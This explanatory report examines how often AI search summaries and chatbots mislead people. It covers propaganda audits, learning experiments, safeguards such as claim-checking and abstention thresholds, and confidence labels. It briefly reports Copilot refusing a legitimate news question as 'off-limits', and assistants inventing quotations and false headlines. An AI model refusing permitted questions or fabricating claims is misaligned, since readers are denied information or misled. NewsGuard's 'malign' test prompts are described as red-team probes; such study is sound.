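### How many people AI summaries have misled

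Nobody appears to have measured how many people hold a false belief because of an AI summary. Multiplying the existing figures wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because Oumi's 9% error rate comes from trivia questions and the gap of almost 39 points comes from a planted error about a road sign. Readers might accept a wrong answer to a trivia question much more or much less often than an error about a road sign.

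Researchers could directly measure how often wrong AI Overviews mislead people by building on Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which a browser extension removed Overviews for some people at random. They could save the Overviews that everyone else saw, check which ones were wrong, and question both groups about those facts a few days later. If 12% of the people who had seen a wrong Overview gave its answer, compared with 4% of similar people whose Overview had been removed, the Overviews would have misled about 8% of those who saw them. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks and satisfaction instead, so their experiment can't provide this figure.

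## Whether people would be better informed without AI answers

Even an exact count of the people misled by AI answers would cover only one side of the comparison in premise 5. Oumi's 9% error rate for AI Overviews would be a strong argument against them if the pages people would otherwise read got the same facts wrong 2% of the time, but the Overviews would be an improvement if those pages were wrong 20% of the time.

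Without AI answers, some people would have read nothing, so they would have avoided new falsehoods but kept the ones they already believed. A man who thinks antibiotics cure colds may never open a medical website, but he might read two sentences above his search results that explain why they don't.

To test premise 5, researchers have to compare AI products with the alternatives, either by asking both the same questions or by giving some people an AI tool and others something else.

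### Propaganda in chatbots and search results

In June 2026, Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. In a test, the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. None of the chatbots accepted that Ukraine had done so.

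Abu-Fadel (2026) describes the full test in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR asked six chatbots and four search engines these questions. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the narrative, and a page of ordinary results failed if its relevant links led only to false information.

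| Product | Responses | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First page of ordinary results | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above the results | 62 | More than 15% |

The search engines did worse than the chatbots even though the scoring was more lenient towards them. A page with one accurate link and five false ones passed, whichever link a reader would have opened. But the test used only 30 questions, the same ones for every product, so a few awkward questions could have changed the gap considerably.

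The result for AI summaries depends heavily on the search engine. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half, and most of those failed. DuckDuckGo's results were in between. Bing's poor results, which come from at most 14 summaries, therefore lower the average for AI summaries, which most people know through Google.

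Google objected that many of the "failures" still gave useful context and links, and that the queries were rare. The objection about rare queries is fair, but it applies to the chatbots' good results too, because loaded questions about foreign propaganda are poor evidence of what happens when people search for symptoms or train times.

A chatbot can also add a false detail of its own. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

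### Why NewsGuard's own audits look worse

NewsGuard also audits chatbots regularly, and its figures are much less favourable. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims and ask each chatbot about each one in three ways. An "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true, and a "malign" prompt is designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation. NewsGuard counts an answer that repeats the claim as misinformation even if the answer urges caution.

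The results below come from two NewsGuard reports, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking rates for the two Augusts equal 100 percent minus the rates for the other two categories.

| Share of answers | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
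| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The near doubling in the headline refers to the share of answers that repeated a falsehood, which rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But debunking also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Whether this left people better off depends on what they used to do after a refusal. If they went on to find a reliable article, the refusals had protected them.

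The jump from 20% to 35% within a month suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of claims, so comparing two single months is weak evidence of a trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026.

Malign prompts explain part of the gap between that 28% and the 7% in NPR's test. They make up a third of each audit, whereas NPR asked questions that someone might type into a search engine. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends these prompts on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to include them, but someone who asks for a false article isn't misinformed by getting one, so the results for these prompts aren't direct evidence about premise 5.

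But they can't explain the whole gap. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in response to 24% of typical user prompts in English.

Timing probably matters too. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, while some of NPR's narratives were several months old, which gave reporters time to refute them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that some chatbots corrected a false answer within days, often citing Full Fact's articles. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected narratives 93% of the time if a certified fact-checker had addressed them and 76% of the time if none had.

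Differences in scoring may explain much of the rest. NPR's chatbots debunked the narrative in only about three quarters of their answers. Nearly one in five answers neither debunked it nor failed, and NewsGuard might have counted some of those as misinformation.

NewsGuard's audits show that chatbots are unreliable while a rumour is new. But the audits don't include search engines, which may also return few accurate pages at that stage, so they can't show that people would be better informed without a chatbot.

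### What people learn with each tool

Experiments can measure what people believe after using a tool, which NPR's test could not do. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the United Kingdom how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search without AI features, and rated the statements again. The two topics each person did not research served as a comparison.

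Research with either tool made people better informed, though only slightly:

| Average change in agreement, on a seven-point scale | Chatbot | Search |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| False statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |

The chatbot's figures look better, but the difference could be due to chance. People with a chatbot finished about 10% sooner. In further trials, instructing GPT-4o to argue for one side, or to support whatever the user already believed, did not detectably change how much people believed the statements.

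Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increase knowledge to the same extent, which is slightly more than their data show. On the scale of their statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and they had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 between the tools as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02 in the chatbots' favour, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore can't rule out that chatbots were noticeably worse or better than search.

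Taylor and Richey reached a similar result in the United States. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help in two nationally representative experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those with Google. Compared with Google, using ChatGPT directly also improved people's understanding of what they had researched.

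These experiments covered topics that people have written about for years, which suits models that answer from memory, as the chatbots in the British trial did. News may be different. *The News with ChatGPT* describes an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. People reported learning more with a news search based on GPT-4o than with Google News, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones after using it.

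### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Most of Luettgau's team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the institute accepts that chatbots make factual errors but concludes that widespread concerns about their effect on politics and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". If people learn as much from a chatbot as from a search engine, switching from one to the other shouldn't leave them less informed.

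In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of a narrower fear, that Russia is flooding the web with propaganda to corrupt chatbots' answers. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). When chatbots did cite Kremlin-linked sites, the researchers thought the more likely reason was a lack of credible pages on the subject. That lack would also affect ordinary search.

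The best reply to the sceptics is that a single answer removes the competing sources that would let a reader notice an error. Suppose a council's website gives 4 May as the date a bridge will reopen, and a local newspaper gives 14 May. Someone who sees both dates in a list of search results knows that one must be wrong. If a chatbot answers only "4 May", they have no reason to look further.

Average scores can hide this harm. In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose between cars, those with an AI tool fell behind only on the last of the five pairs, by 46 percentage points. Averaged over all five pairs, the gap would be about nine points. People using a chatbot that is usually right could score as well on average as people using a search engine, but do much worse whenever the chatbot is wrong.

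Links in AI answers don't necessarily lead people to read other sources. In PsyPost, a researcher describes an experiment with a version of GPT that supplied live web links with its answers. Once people had read the summary, they weren't motivated to explore the original sources, and they developed shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google. People with shallower knowledge have less to check later claims against, even if what they know is true.

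The reply is limited because competing sources help only people who see them. Agarwal and Sen found that when they removed the AI Overview from searches, more than half of those searches still ended without a click. On 15% of the first pages in NPR's test, every relevant link was false, so nothing there contradicted the falsehood. Readers who see both versions can also choose the wrong one. The reply shows why an AI error can be harder to escape than an error on one web page, but it doesn't show that AI answers leave people worse informed on average.

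### Who gains and who loses

People who would otherwise have read nothing probably gain the most, provided the answers are usually right. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot built on California's official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than voters who had the digital guide. It also made finding information seem easier to less-informed voters.

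The chatbot in that experiment used a reliable document that someone had chosen for it. AI search finds its own sources, so someone who already knows where to find a reliable page can end up worse informed by reading the summary instead. The Alaskan hunter is a likely example. Without an AI Overview, she might have opened the state's hunting regulations, which vary by region. If she had found nothing there, she might have asked a wildlife officer before she went out rather than after.

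AI answers can leave the same person better informed on one subject and worse informed on another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that he often starts with chatbots and Google's AI Mode when a subject is outside his expertise, partly because these tools can find debunks written in other languages. Someone with his experience is also more likely than most people to check the answers.

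Chatbots can also repeat more falsehoods in some languages than in others. In the audit that Lin and Blachez describe, chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin, nine percentage points more than in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap partly to the sources available in each language. Mandarin speakers might therefore find just as many falsehoods in ordinary search results, so the audit can't show whether the chatbots left them less informed.

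The evidence so far on assistants is against premise 5 for widely covered political subjects. People who use assistants learn more than people who look nothing up, and about as much as people who search. The case for premise 5 is stronger for breaking news, where chatbots repeat more falsehoods and one experiment found that people became worse at recognising falsehoods.

Summaries in search results need a different comparison, because readers can still see the links. A false summary does the most harm when the links below it would have given the reader the truth, and a true one does the most good when they would have misled. NPR's totals don't show how often either happened. They are stronger evidence against Bing's summaries than against Google's, and only on propaganda. Researchers don't appear to have compared what people know after seeing the same results with and without a genuine AI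 Overview, so premise 5 has been neither proved nor refuted for these summaries.

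## How products try to prevent or withhold false answers

Reducing the number of false AI answers would mean fewer people are misled, even if AI answers leave people better informed overall. Before readers see an answer, companies can control which source material the model uses, check its draft, or withhold answers that are doubtful or on risky subjects. They can also correct an answer after someone complains, which protects later readers. Outsiders find these measures hard to evaluate because they usually see only the finished answer.

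### Keeping the model to the retrieved text

The simplest way to keep an answer based on its sources is to add an instruction to the model's input, such as "Use only the pages below, and say so if they don't contain the answer." Developers can also train the model on examples where the page doesn't help and the correct reply says so. The strictest method is to show only sentences copied from a page. This rules out invented wording, but a copied sentence can still mislead out of context.

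There is reasonable evidence that fetching pages helps. Models in Google's FACTS benchmark scored higher with web search than from memory, though on different tasks. There is much less evidence that forbidding a model to go beyond the pages it fetches helps. AI Overviews became more accurate while their links supported fewer of the correct answers, which suggests that Google doesn't strictly confine the model to the pages it links to. Instructions alone may not work, since most models overgeneralised scientific findings more often when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them to avoid inaccuracies.

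The EBU study of AI assistants offers some incidental evidence about steering assistants toward particular sources, because each broadcaster told them to use its own coverage where possible. Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not done one. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide based on errors from the study, lists this as a failure of logic. Perplexity also told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published relevant articles. A model that can use fewer pages will more often fail to find an answer, and Perplexity handled that badly in both cases.

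Restricting the model to its source pages doesn't help when a page is out of date. Microsoft's Copilot told the BBC that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC page from 2006. A strict version of this rule would also stop a model from using correct knowledge from its training to fix a mistake on a page.

### Checking the draft claim by claim

A system can also write a draft and check it before showing it. Take the invented Harbour Museum notice, which gives the price as £6 and misprints the opening year as 1962. Suppose the draft reads: "The museum opened in 1962. Admission costs £9 and is free on Sundays." The check has four steps:

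1. A model splits the draft into three atomic claims, about the year, the price and Sundays.
2. It looks for the passage in the notice that bears on each claim.
3. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent.
4. It removes or rewrites the claims that fail, so £9 becomes £6.

The wrong year survives because the notice supports it.

Xu and colleagues used the same method to audit finished AI Overviews, and people almost always agreed with the model's verdicts. However, the model missed about one in six facts when it split up the text, and a checker in a product would let those facts through. In the best case, it would catch every unsupported claim among the rest. If such claims were equally common among the missed facts, the share of unsupported claims would then fall from the 11.0% found in the audit to about 1.8% (11.0 ÷ 6). No company appears to have published a comparison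 of a live search product with and without this kind of check.

Checking takes time and computing power, and people expect search results almost immediately. An Overview with 13 claims and eight cited pages requires 104 comparisons if the system checks every claim against every page. Developers can reduce the work by checking several claims together or checking only names, numbers and dates.

Removing unsupported text can also do harm, because a statement may be true even if none of the fetched pages mentions it. If the draft reads "Admission is free on Sundays for local residents" and the checker can't find the condition about residents, deleting "for local residents" could make a true sentence false. A checker must also work out who a page is about. The Aachen court found that Google could easily have checked its false statements about a doctor, but a check that only matched wording might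 have accepted a page about the other professor as support.

Some checks don't need a language model. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity invented two quotations, one of them under the heading "Key quotes". Ordinary software could have searched the cited pages for those exact words. It could also test each link before the user sees it, which would catch addresses that have never existed. These checks need little computing power, but they can't show whether a genuine quotation supports the point the answer makes.

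### Withholding doubtful answers

To decide when to abstain, a system needs to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, prompt the model to rate its confidence, or generate several answers and check whether they are consistent. The developer sets a threshold, and the system withholds any answer that scores below it.

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

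| Confidence score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 582 | 18 |
| 70% to just under 90% | 205 | 45 |
| 50% to just under 70% | 60 | 40 |
| Below 50% | 15 | 35 |

The developer can now compare thresholds:

| Threshold | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Share of shown answers that are wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 862 | 138 | 13.8% | 0 |
| 50% | 847 | 103 | 10.8% | 15 |
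| 70% | 787 | 63 | 7.4% | 75 |
| 90% | 582 | 18 | 3.0% | 280 |

The 50% threshold is worth using, since it removes 35 wrong answers and only 15 right ones. Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% removes another 45 wrong answers but also 205 right ones, or between four and five right answers for each wrong one. That is probably too many for questions about film running times, but it may be worth it for medicine doses. It also depends on how easily readers can find the answer themselves. If most of the 205 people who would have received a right answer find it in the first link, they lose only a few seconds.

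The threshold helps only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. If the scores were random, withholding 400 of the 1,000 answers would leave about 517 right and 83 wrong, and the error rate would still be 13.8%.

Abstention has better experimental support than the other measures. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy. Answering twice takes more computation, and the method would not catch an error that the model repeats, such as one copied from an old page that it reads both times.

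In 2025, assistants rarely declined to answer questions about the news. The EBU counted 17 refusals to 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the first BBC study. Some of those refusals came from rules about sensitive subjects rather than from low confidence. The low refusal rate, together with significant accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers, suggests that the companies were not using strict confidence thresholds for news at the time. The figures may be out of date, since some newer models decline many of the difficult questions in benchmarks.

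### Leaving out whole subjects

A company can stop its product from writing any summaries on a given subject. Software classifies each query before the model writes anything, and people who ask about a restricted subject see only ordinary search results. This prevents every false summary on that subject if the software classifies the query correctly. Google does this for some breaking news, such as the latest on the Iran war.

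About 70 British health organisations contributed to Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, compiled in 2025, which asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health in the UK until it had resolved problems with accuracy and safety. In one example, an AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Many of them need those foods to keep their weight up, and patients who lose too much weight may be unable to have treatment.

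A suspension would also withhold correct answers. If nine in ten health summaries were right, it would remove nine correct ones for every wrong one. That could still be worthwhile, since bad dietary advice might cause a patient to lose their treatment, while the other nine readers could still open the links. But people who would read nothing without a summary, or whose first link is worse than the summary, would be worse off.

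Deciding which queries belong to a subject is also hard. The mental health charity Mind pointed out that someone experiencing psychosis might search for "I'm being spied on". The resulting AI Overview could encourage the delusion by focusing on how to identify the spy. The query contains no medical words, so a simple health filter would miss it. A filter broad enough to catch it would also withhold advice from someone who had found a hidden camera.

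Restrictions can also block answers about ordinary news. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small town was accused of abusing patients. It was one of Norway's biggest stories, but Copilot declined to answer because the subject was "off-limits". The EBU toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure.

### Apple's false headlines

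In December 2024, some iPhones displayed a notification under the BBC's name that included the line "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who had been charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had written the line while summarizing the BBC's alerts.

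Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, noted a similar error in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, became "Netanyahu arrested". He understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, with about three billion parameters, and concluded that it was irresponsible to publish such headlines without human review. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports that the BBC also complained about summaries that falsely named a darts champion and wrongly said that a tennis player had come out.

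Apple first replied that the summaries were optional and that it was improving them with user feedback. In January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. According to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics, added a warning about errors to the settings, and let people turn off summaries for individual apps from the lock screen. The BBC welcomed the pause. The A.V. Club's *Apple Intelligence will stop summarizing news notifications (for now)* questioned how a summary could improve on a journalist's own headline.

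That is a good objection, because a headline is already a summary and has few words that can be cut. Removing "warrant" made the Netanyahu headline false. Readers lost little from the suspension, since they still received the original alerts.

The feature came back in 2025 with iOS 26, first in test versions and then in the September release. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* describes a separate option for news and entertainment, with a warning in red that summaries may change a headline's meaning. News summaries also look different from other apps' summaries, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.

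It is less clear whether the summaries themselves improved. 9to5Mac reported after the release that Apple had not said much about what had changed. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described further strange news summaries in the test version. Apple doesn't appear to have published error rates from before or after the suspension, so outsiders can't compare the accuracy of the two versions.

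### The liver test results

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that several AI Overviews gave misleading health advice, including one for the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Patient Information Forum had included the same example in its 2025 document, where the British Liver Trust explained that the first summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of the pages it cited were American and one was Indian, and the figures could differ by up to a factor of ten from those considered normal in the UK.

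The missing context mattered even more, because some people with serious liver disease have normal results. They could compare their numbers with the list, feel reassured and skip a follow-up appointment. About 20% of people with results outside the range have a healthy liver and may worry unnecessarily.

Later that month, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the Overviews for this question and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches showed short extracts from ordinary results instead. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that slightly different queries, such as "lft reference range", still produced Overviews, which Google said it was reviewing. According to Attack of the Fanboy, TechCrunch found that those Overviews had also disappeared within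 hours.

Google declined to comment on individual removals. It told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it. The charities could also be right, because a range for test results can match a reputable American page and still be wrong for a British woman whose results came from her local hospital. A claim-by-claim check could therefore approve every number in an answer that is wrong for her. To prevent this error, the system would have to ask about the reader, state whom the numbers apply to, or show no summary.

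The removals did not lead to a general suspension. Search Engine Journal reported that Google later dropped "What People Suggest", a health feature that showed forum-style perspectives, but made new investments in medical education and video tools. In August 2026, McPhee reported in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that Google's AI summaries of health searches were extensive and were taking traffic from charities.

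### Correcting one answer at a time

The liver case shows that a company can act quickly on a specific complaint, but the charity had identified the problem in early 2025, about a year before the removals. The fix also applied only to certain queries. British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the changes but warned that rewording a question might still produce a misleading summary.

The same query can also produce different answers. NHS Knowledge and Library Services' *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode* found that small changes in wording altered the summaries' emphasis and sources, and that even repeating the same question produced variations. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the company has fixed an error, and a list of blocked queries will always miss some wordings.

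An AI Overview wrongly described secondary progressive multiple sclerosis (MS) as a stage that follows primary progressive MS, when they are separate diagnoses with very different treatments. The MS Society, a British charity for people with the disease, published a web page that answered the exact question, and the Overview became correct. The Patient Information Forum says this "retrained" the result, but more likely Google's system found the new page and the model itself stayed the same.

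This remedy could work for every wording that leads the system to the new page. But the charity found the error only by chance, and it can't publish a page for every mistake Google might make. The remedy also relies on the same weakness that lets people plant falsehoods, since one page written to answer an exact question can change what the AI tells everyone who asks it.

### What the EBU and BBC ask of developers

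According to the toolkit from the EBU and BBC, a good answer to a news question should be accurate, provide the necessary context, distinguish opinion from fact, and link its main claims to pages that contain them. The toolkit also classifies 38 kinds of failure, with examples. In one example, Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to another Gemini conversation.

Some of these standards conflict in practice. Developers are supposed to avoid errors but also answer legitimate questions, and the toolkit doesn't specify how many right answers they should withhold to prevent a wrong one. It says only that they should restrict answers to an appropriate level and convey how certain a claim is. These are goals rather than methods, although developers could use the list of failures to test a product before and after a change.

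The EBU also wants companies to publish their results regularly for each language and country. Such figures would show whether a fix that works in English also works in Lithuanian. The EBU and its members have pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism.

### What the companies report

Companies describe their safeguards more readily than they publish results. Google told Gizmodo that it invests significantly in the quality of AI Overviews and that "the vast majority provide accurate information", but its statement didn't include an error rate or the clinicians' findings on each example.

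In November 2026, Google released a document called "Attribution and factuality in Search generative AI features". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, says it gives a lot of information about how Google chooses the links for its AI answers. The document should help website owners and auditors understand the intended process, but only testing the answers can show how often the links support them.

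OpenAI's researchers argue that models give false answers because ordinary grading rewards guessing, and that tests should penalise wrong answers. They have also published experiments on models, which are better evidence than a general promise of improvement but don't show how often the public version of ChatGPT now withholds a wrong answer.

### Publishers' control over their pages

Publishers can try to keep their work out of AI answers. Until recently this was difficult with Google, because publishers also wanted to appear in its ordinary search results. On 3 June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI search features such as AI Overviews, and to attribute their content with clear links. Publishers can also refuse to let Google use their content to fine-tune its models, which means training them further for particular purposes.

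Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to comply in full and must publish compliance reports every six months for the first year. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the order covers charities as well as newspapers.

Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google would introduce the opt-out worldwide and that sites using it would not lose their search ranking. Maxwell (2026) explained in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* that website owners control it through a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for them. Google was rolling it out by 1 August, according to Southern (2026) in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Control over individual pages will take longer. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers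 AI opt out rights today* reported that Google considered this feasible but needed the full nine months.

These controls give publishers more bargaining power, but they could make AI answers less accurate. If the British Liver Trust opted out, Google could no longer use its pages in an AI Overview about liver tests but could still write one from other sites. The Overview wouldn't misquote the charity's advice, but readers might get a worse answer. The effect on accuracy would depend on how many reliable sites opted out and whether Google then showed fewer summaries on those subjects.

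Opting out of AI summaries may not keep a publisher's words out of them. The health company Bupa found that a dental practice had copied one of its blog posts, and that Google's AI summary cited the copy instead of the original. An opt-out setting on Bupa's website would not apply to the copy on the dental practice's site.

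## Whether warnings, confidence labels and links are enough

Companies can also show doubtful answers and help readers judge them, so that correct answers aren't withheld. Google ends its AI Overviews with "AI responses may include mistakes" in small grey text, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. On medical and legal searches, it also advises readers to consult a professional. Other designs rate the system's confidence, highlight doubtful passages or show the sources.

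The argument for these measures is that people needn't be misled by an answer if they know it may be wrong and can check it. It has four premises:

1. Readers notice the warning and understand it.
2. It makes them doubt false statements more than true ones.
3. Readers who doubt a statement check it.
4. Checking exposes the error.

If all four were true, a product could keep giving useful answers, and its mistakes would do little harm. Readers could also decide how careful to be, which makes sense because they usually know better than Google how they will use the answer.

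### The same warning on every answer

A general disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. At the 9% error rate in Oumi's second test, a reader who rejected every answer because of the disclaimer would lose about ten right answers for each wrong one avoided. The disclaimer may still help someone who thinks AI doesn't make mistakes, or remind people to check when a lot is at stake.

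The evidence on general labels is indirect and not encouraging. An AI label did not protect people's memory in an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, and Li and Aral found only weak evidence that such a label lowers trust. Both experiments tested labels about who wrote the text. An explicit warning about mistakes might do more, especially if it came before the answer. TCI Law, a German law firm, doubts that Google's warning is enough, because it is inconspicuous and comes last.

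### What people think "confident" means

A confidence label can vary between answers, so it could in principle help readers find the errors. Warren, Eser and colleagues studied such labels through interviews, a survey and an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

In hour-long interviews in March 2025, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly discussed mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups showed confidence in the answer as a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "reliable sources agree".

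All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Their interpretations of a percentage included:

- the probability that the answer was correct;
- the share of the answer that was accurate;
- how closely the answer matched its source.

One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several participants changed their interpretation during the interview.

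How readers interpret a confidence label affects whether they check the answer. If "85% confident" means an 85% chance of being right, about one such answer in seven is wrong, and a careful reader would check a medicine dose, but someone who thinks the label means "already checked" has no reason to. A percentage that measures agreement with a source can also mislead a reader who takes it as the chance that the answer is true.

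Most of the eight participants preferred confidence shown as a percentage rather than in words because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Participants often used confidence to decide how much checking to do, and many wanted sources as well. They could accept a low-confidence answer that turned out to be right, but a high-confidence answer that was wrong would seriously damage their trust, and one said they would probably not use AI again.

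### How often people say they check

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, only 39 said they never checked AI answers and only 14 said they always did. The other 947 checked some of the time, most often by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or looking at what other people had written about the subject. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways to check.

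About four in five respondents had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. The most common reasons for checking answers were to be sure of the facts (58.5%) and to be sure before passing them on (52.2%), while 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important. For health questions, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and entertainment.

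These answers suggest that people want help checking, but they are weak evidence that people check often. Records of real searches show few clicks on sources, and "some of the time" could mean checking one AI answer in a hundred.

### An experiment with 5,151 people

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested the labels on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high.

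The researchers also varied what accompanied the answer:

| Version | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No indicator | The answer alone |
| Label | "High" or "low" confidence in small text |
| Bubble | The same label in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% confidence |
| Sources | Source icons |
| Sources and wording | Source icons, and a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check |

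Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, their trust in the chatbot, and their overall impression of it. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust and overall impression again.

Before the reveal, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers 3.77 for accuracy on average and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator was unrelated to whether an answer was right, but it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Answers marked as high-confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62.

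The type of indicator made little difference to trust. Plain labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. No type significantly changed initial trust compared with showing the answer alone.

Accurate labels would help more than these, which the researchers assigned without regard to whether the answers were right. If a system marked every right answer "high" and every wrong one "low", and the two effects simply added up, the gap in perceived accuracy would double to about 0.3 points. Wrong answers would still average about 3.5, closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely inaccurate".

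Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. This result matters to a company that wants to keep its users' trust, but it is weak evidence on whether labels prevent people from being misled. Outside an experiment, usually nobody tells readers the right answer, so many are left with their first impression.

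Trust also fell further, on average, when the indicator had shown high confidence (0.57 points) than when it had shown low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may therefore be safer. Part of the difference could be that people trusted high-confidence answers more to begin with. A company that marked nearly every answer "low" would also create the same problem as general disclaimers.

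People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, regardless of the indicator. Every medical answer, right or wrong, advised people to consult a healthcare professional. The experiment can't show whether that advice made people more cautious, because nobody saw a medical answer without it.

The effects might be larger in real use. Participants saw a single screenshot, couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make. Someone who used the same chatbot for months might learn that its low-confidence answers were often wrong and start to check them, but only if the labels were reliable.

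### Hedges and highlights

A system can express uncertainty in the answer itself instead of using a separate label. Warren and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" changed how much people trusted and relied on a model's answers. The effect depended heavily on the exact phrase. People also differ widely in how they interpret phrases such as "very confident", so the same hedge can lead only some readers to check the answer.

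A hedge over a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful, but highlighting can. Suppose an answer contains ten statements, one of them false, and the system highlights the false one and a true one. A reader who ignores both avoids the error but loses one true statement, which may be worth it. If the system highlights two true statements instead, the reader loses two true statements and may trust the false one more because it isn't highlighted.

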